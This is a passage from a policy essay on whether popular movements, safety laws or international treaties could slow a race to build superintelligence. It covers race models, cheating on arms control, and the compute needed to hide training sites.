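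Advanced AI looks even harder to give up. Campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, and countries have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014, but no binding treaty is in force. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a non-binding General Assembly resolution on such weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Armies have also been using more autonomous drones in Ukraine, so they have more to lose from a ban than when the talks began.

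Lamberth and Scharre also found that fear of retaliation does more than an agreement's legal status to make countries comply. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A campaign that persuaded one country to renounce military AI would therefore do little to restrain its rivals, and that country might not keep its commitment for long.

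A ban limited to superintelligence has some advantages over a ban on military AI in general. Armies do not yet depend on superintelligence, and CNAS notes that countries have sometimes banned weapons before using them, including nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. Only the United States and China have the computers to build it soon, so few governments would have to agree at first. Superintelligence would also have little military value to these governments if they believed that nobody could control it, but they would have strong reason to refuse a ban if they expected to control it themselves.

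A popular movement cannot influence all of these governments in the same way. Hibbard called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" but hoped that dictatorships were gradually disappearing. That has not happened, and the research group Freedom House has recorded a decline in global freedom every year since 2006. A protest movement cannot organise openly against the Chinese army. Such governments may also break treaties, as Soviet leaders did when they secretly built biological weapons after signing a ban on them. Foreign campaigners can influence such a government only by getting their own governments to offer it something or threaten it.

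### Helping a safety-focused project

A popular movement could in principle give a safety-focused project money, recruits and political protection. But Anthropic has not needed a movement's money, because investors have supplied far more. Some employees who might have joined such a project have endorsed a ban on what it aims to build. Employees of rival companies and former judges did support Anthropic in court, but they acted as professionals defending a legal principle, not as part of a mass movement.

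In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey ranked the companies fourth among those who should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists. If a movement ever supports a safety-focused project, the project will probably be public, like the government one in Hibbard's draft.

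But a movement could help private projects by getting a law that slows their competitors. In the race model, a leader who is 0.2 ahead of a completely hostile rival can afford a safety level of only 0.2. Suppose that a law makes every developer maintain a level of at least 0.5. The rival can no longer overtake by taking greater risks than that, so the leader can choose

0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

and still win. The risk of disaster falls from 80 to 30 per cent. This assumes that inspectors can measure safety well enough to enforce the minimum, which they cannot yet do.

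The same law could backfire if the rival is a foreign army that ignores it. The leader must then maintain a safety level of at least 0.5, while the army can win with a level just under 0.3. The risk of disaster is about 70 per cent, slightly lower than without the law, but if disaster is avoided, the army has the AI. Someone who fears the army's victory as much as a disaster would think this worse than having no law. A domestic law therefore helps most against domestic competitors, and helps against foreign ones only while they are too far behind to exploit it.

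### Alarm and cheating

A campaign might also start the race it wants to prevent. To persuade people that superintelligence is dangerous, campaigners have to convince them that it would be extremely powerful, and a government may be persuaded only of the power. Trump showed some sign of this in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", while resisting calls to slow it down for fear of losing ground to China.

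But American officials were talking about a race before most of these protests, and the companies had done far more to advertise AI's power than campaigners had. Warnings have also failed to alarm some officials. Constantin reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dismissed one from a former Anthropic researcher as "fear of data centers, fear of change". Now that governments have noticed AI's power, the objection is a weaker reason for silence, but it is a good reason for campaigners to stress that the builder could lose control, since that makes superintelligence less attractive to an army and more frightening to everyone else.

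The objection about cheating is more serious. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce a treaty on AI while the Chinese government would secretly break it. They think China favours such agreements because it is behind and would gain from slowing everybody else. They also think inspection is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computers.

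Dodge and Hochberg's proposal depends on much of the control they call impossible. To keep chips from China, American officials have to track where the chips go, and the same records would help inspectors check a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that present controls are leaky. They mention three men whom Singapore charged over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud companies. If governments cannot close these leaks, both export controls and arms control will fail.

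Dodge and Hochberg's example of Germany after the First World War also shows that a treaty can fail even when violations are detected. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its army, but they lacked the will to act. A popular movement might supply the will to enforce a treaty on AI, though it could also oppose the sanctions or military threats that enforcement would require.

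Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from nuclear warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can yet detect an AI model's dangers in this way. A treaty that permitted powerful models but banned dangerous behaviour would therefore be very hard to check. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would be easier to check, because large runs need chips, buildings and electricity. Lamberth and Scharre suggest restricting computing hardware for this reason.

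The size of a hidden site matters a great deal. At 40 per cent of their top speed, which is realistic for training, 1,000 H100s would need

10²⁶ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about eight years, to reach California's threshold. With 100,000 H100s it would take a month. So inspectors could afford to miss a site with 1,000 chips, at least at first, but not one with 100,000, which would be much harder to hide.

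This margin shrinks as methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a given language model to roughly a third each year. At that pace, after four years the 1,000 hidden chips could train an equally capable model in about five weeks. Hibbard worried in 2003 that somebody might reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he proposed to regulate. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient methods as well as computers. Inspectors would then have to police what scientists study and publish, which satellites cannot detect, and many people in a free country would resist such policing.
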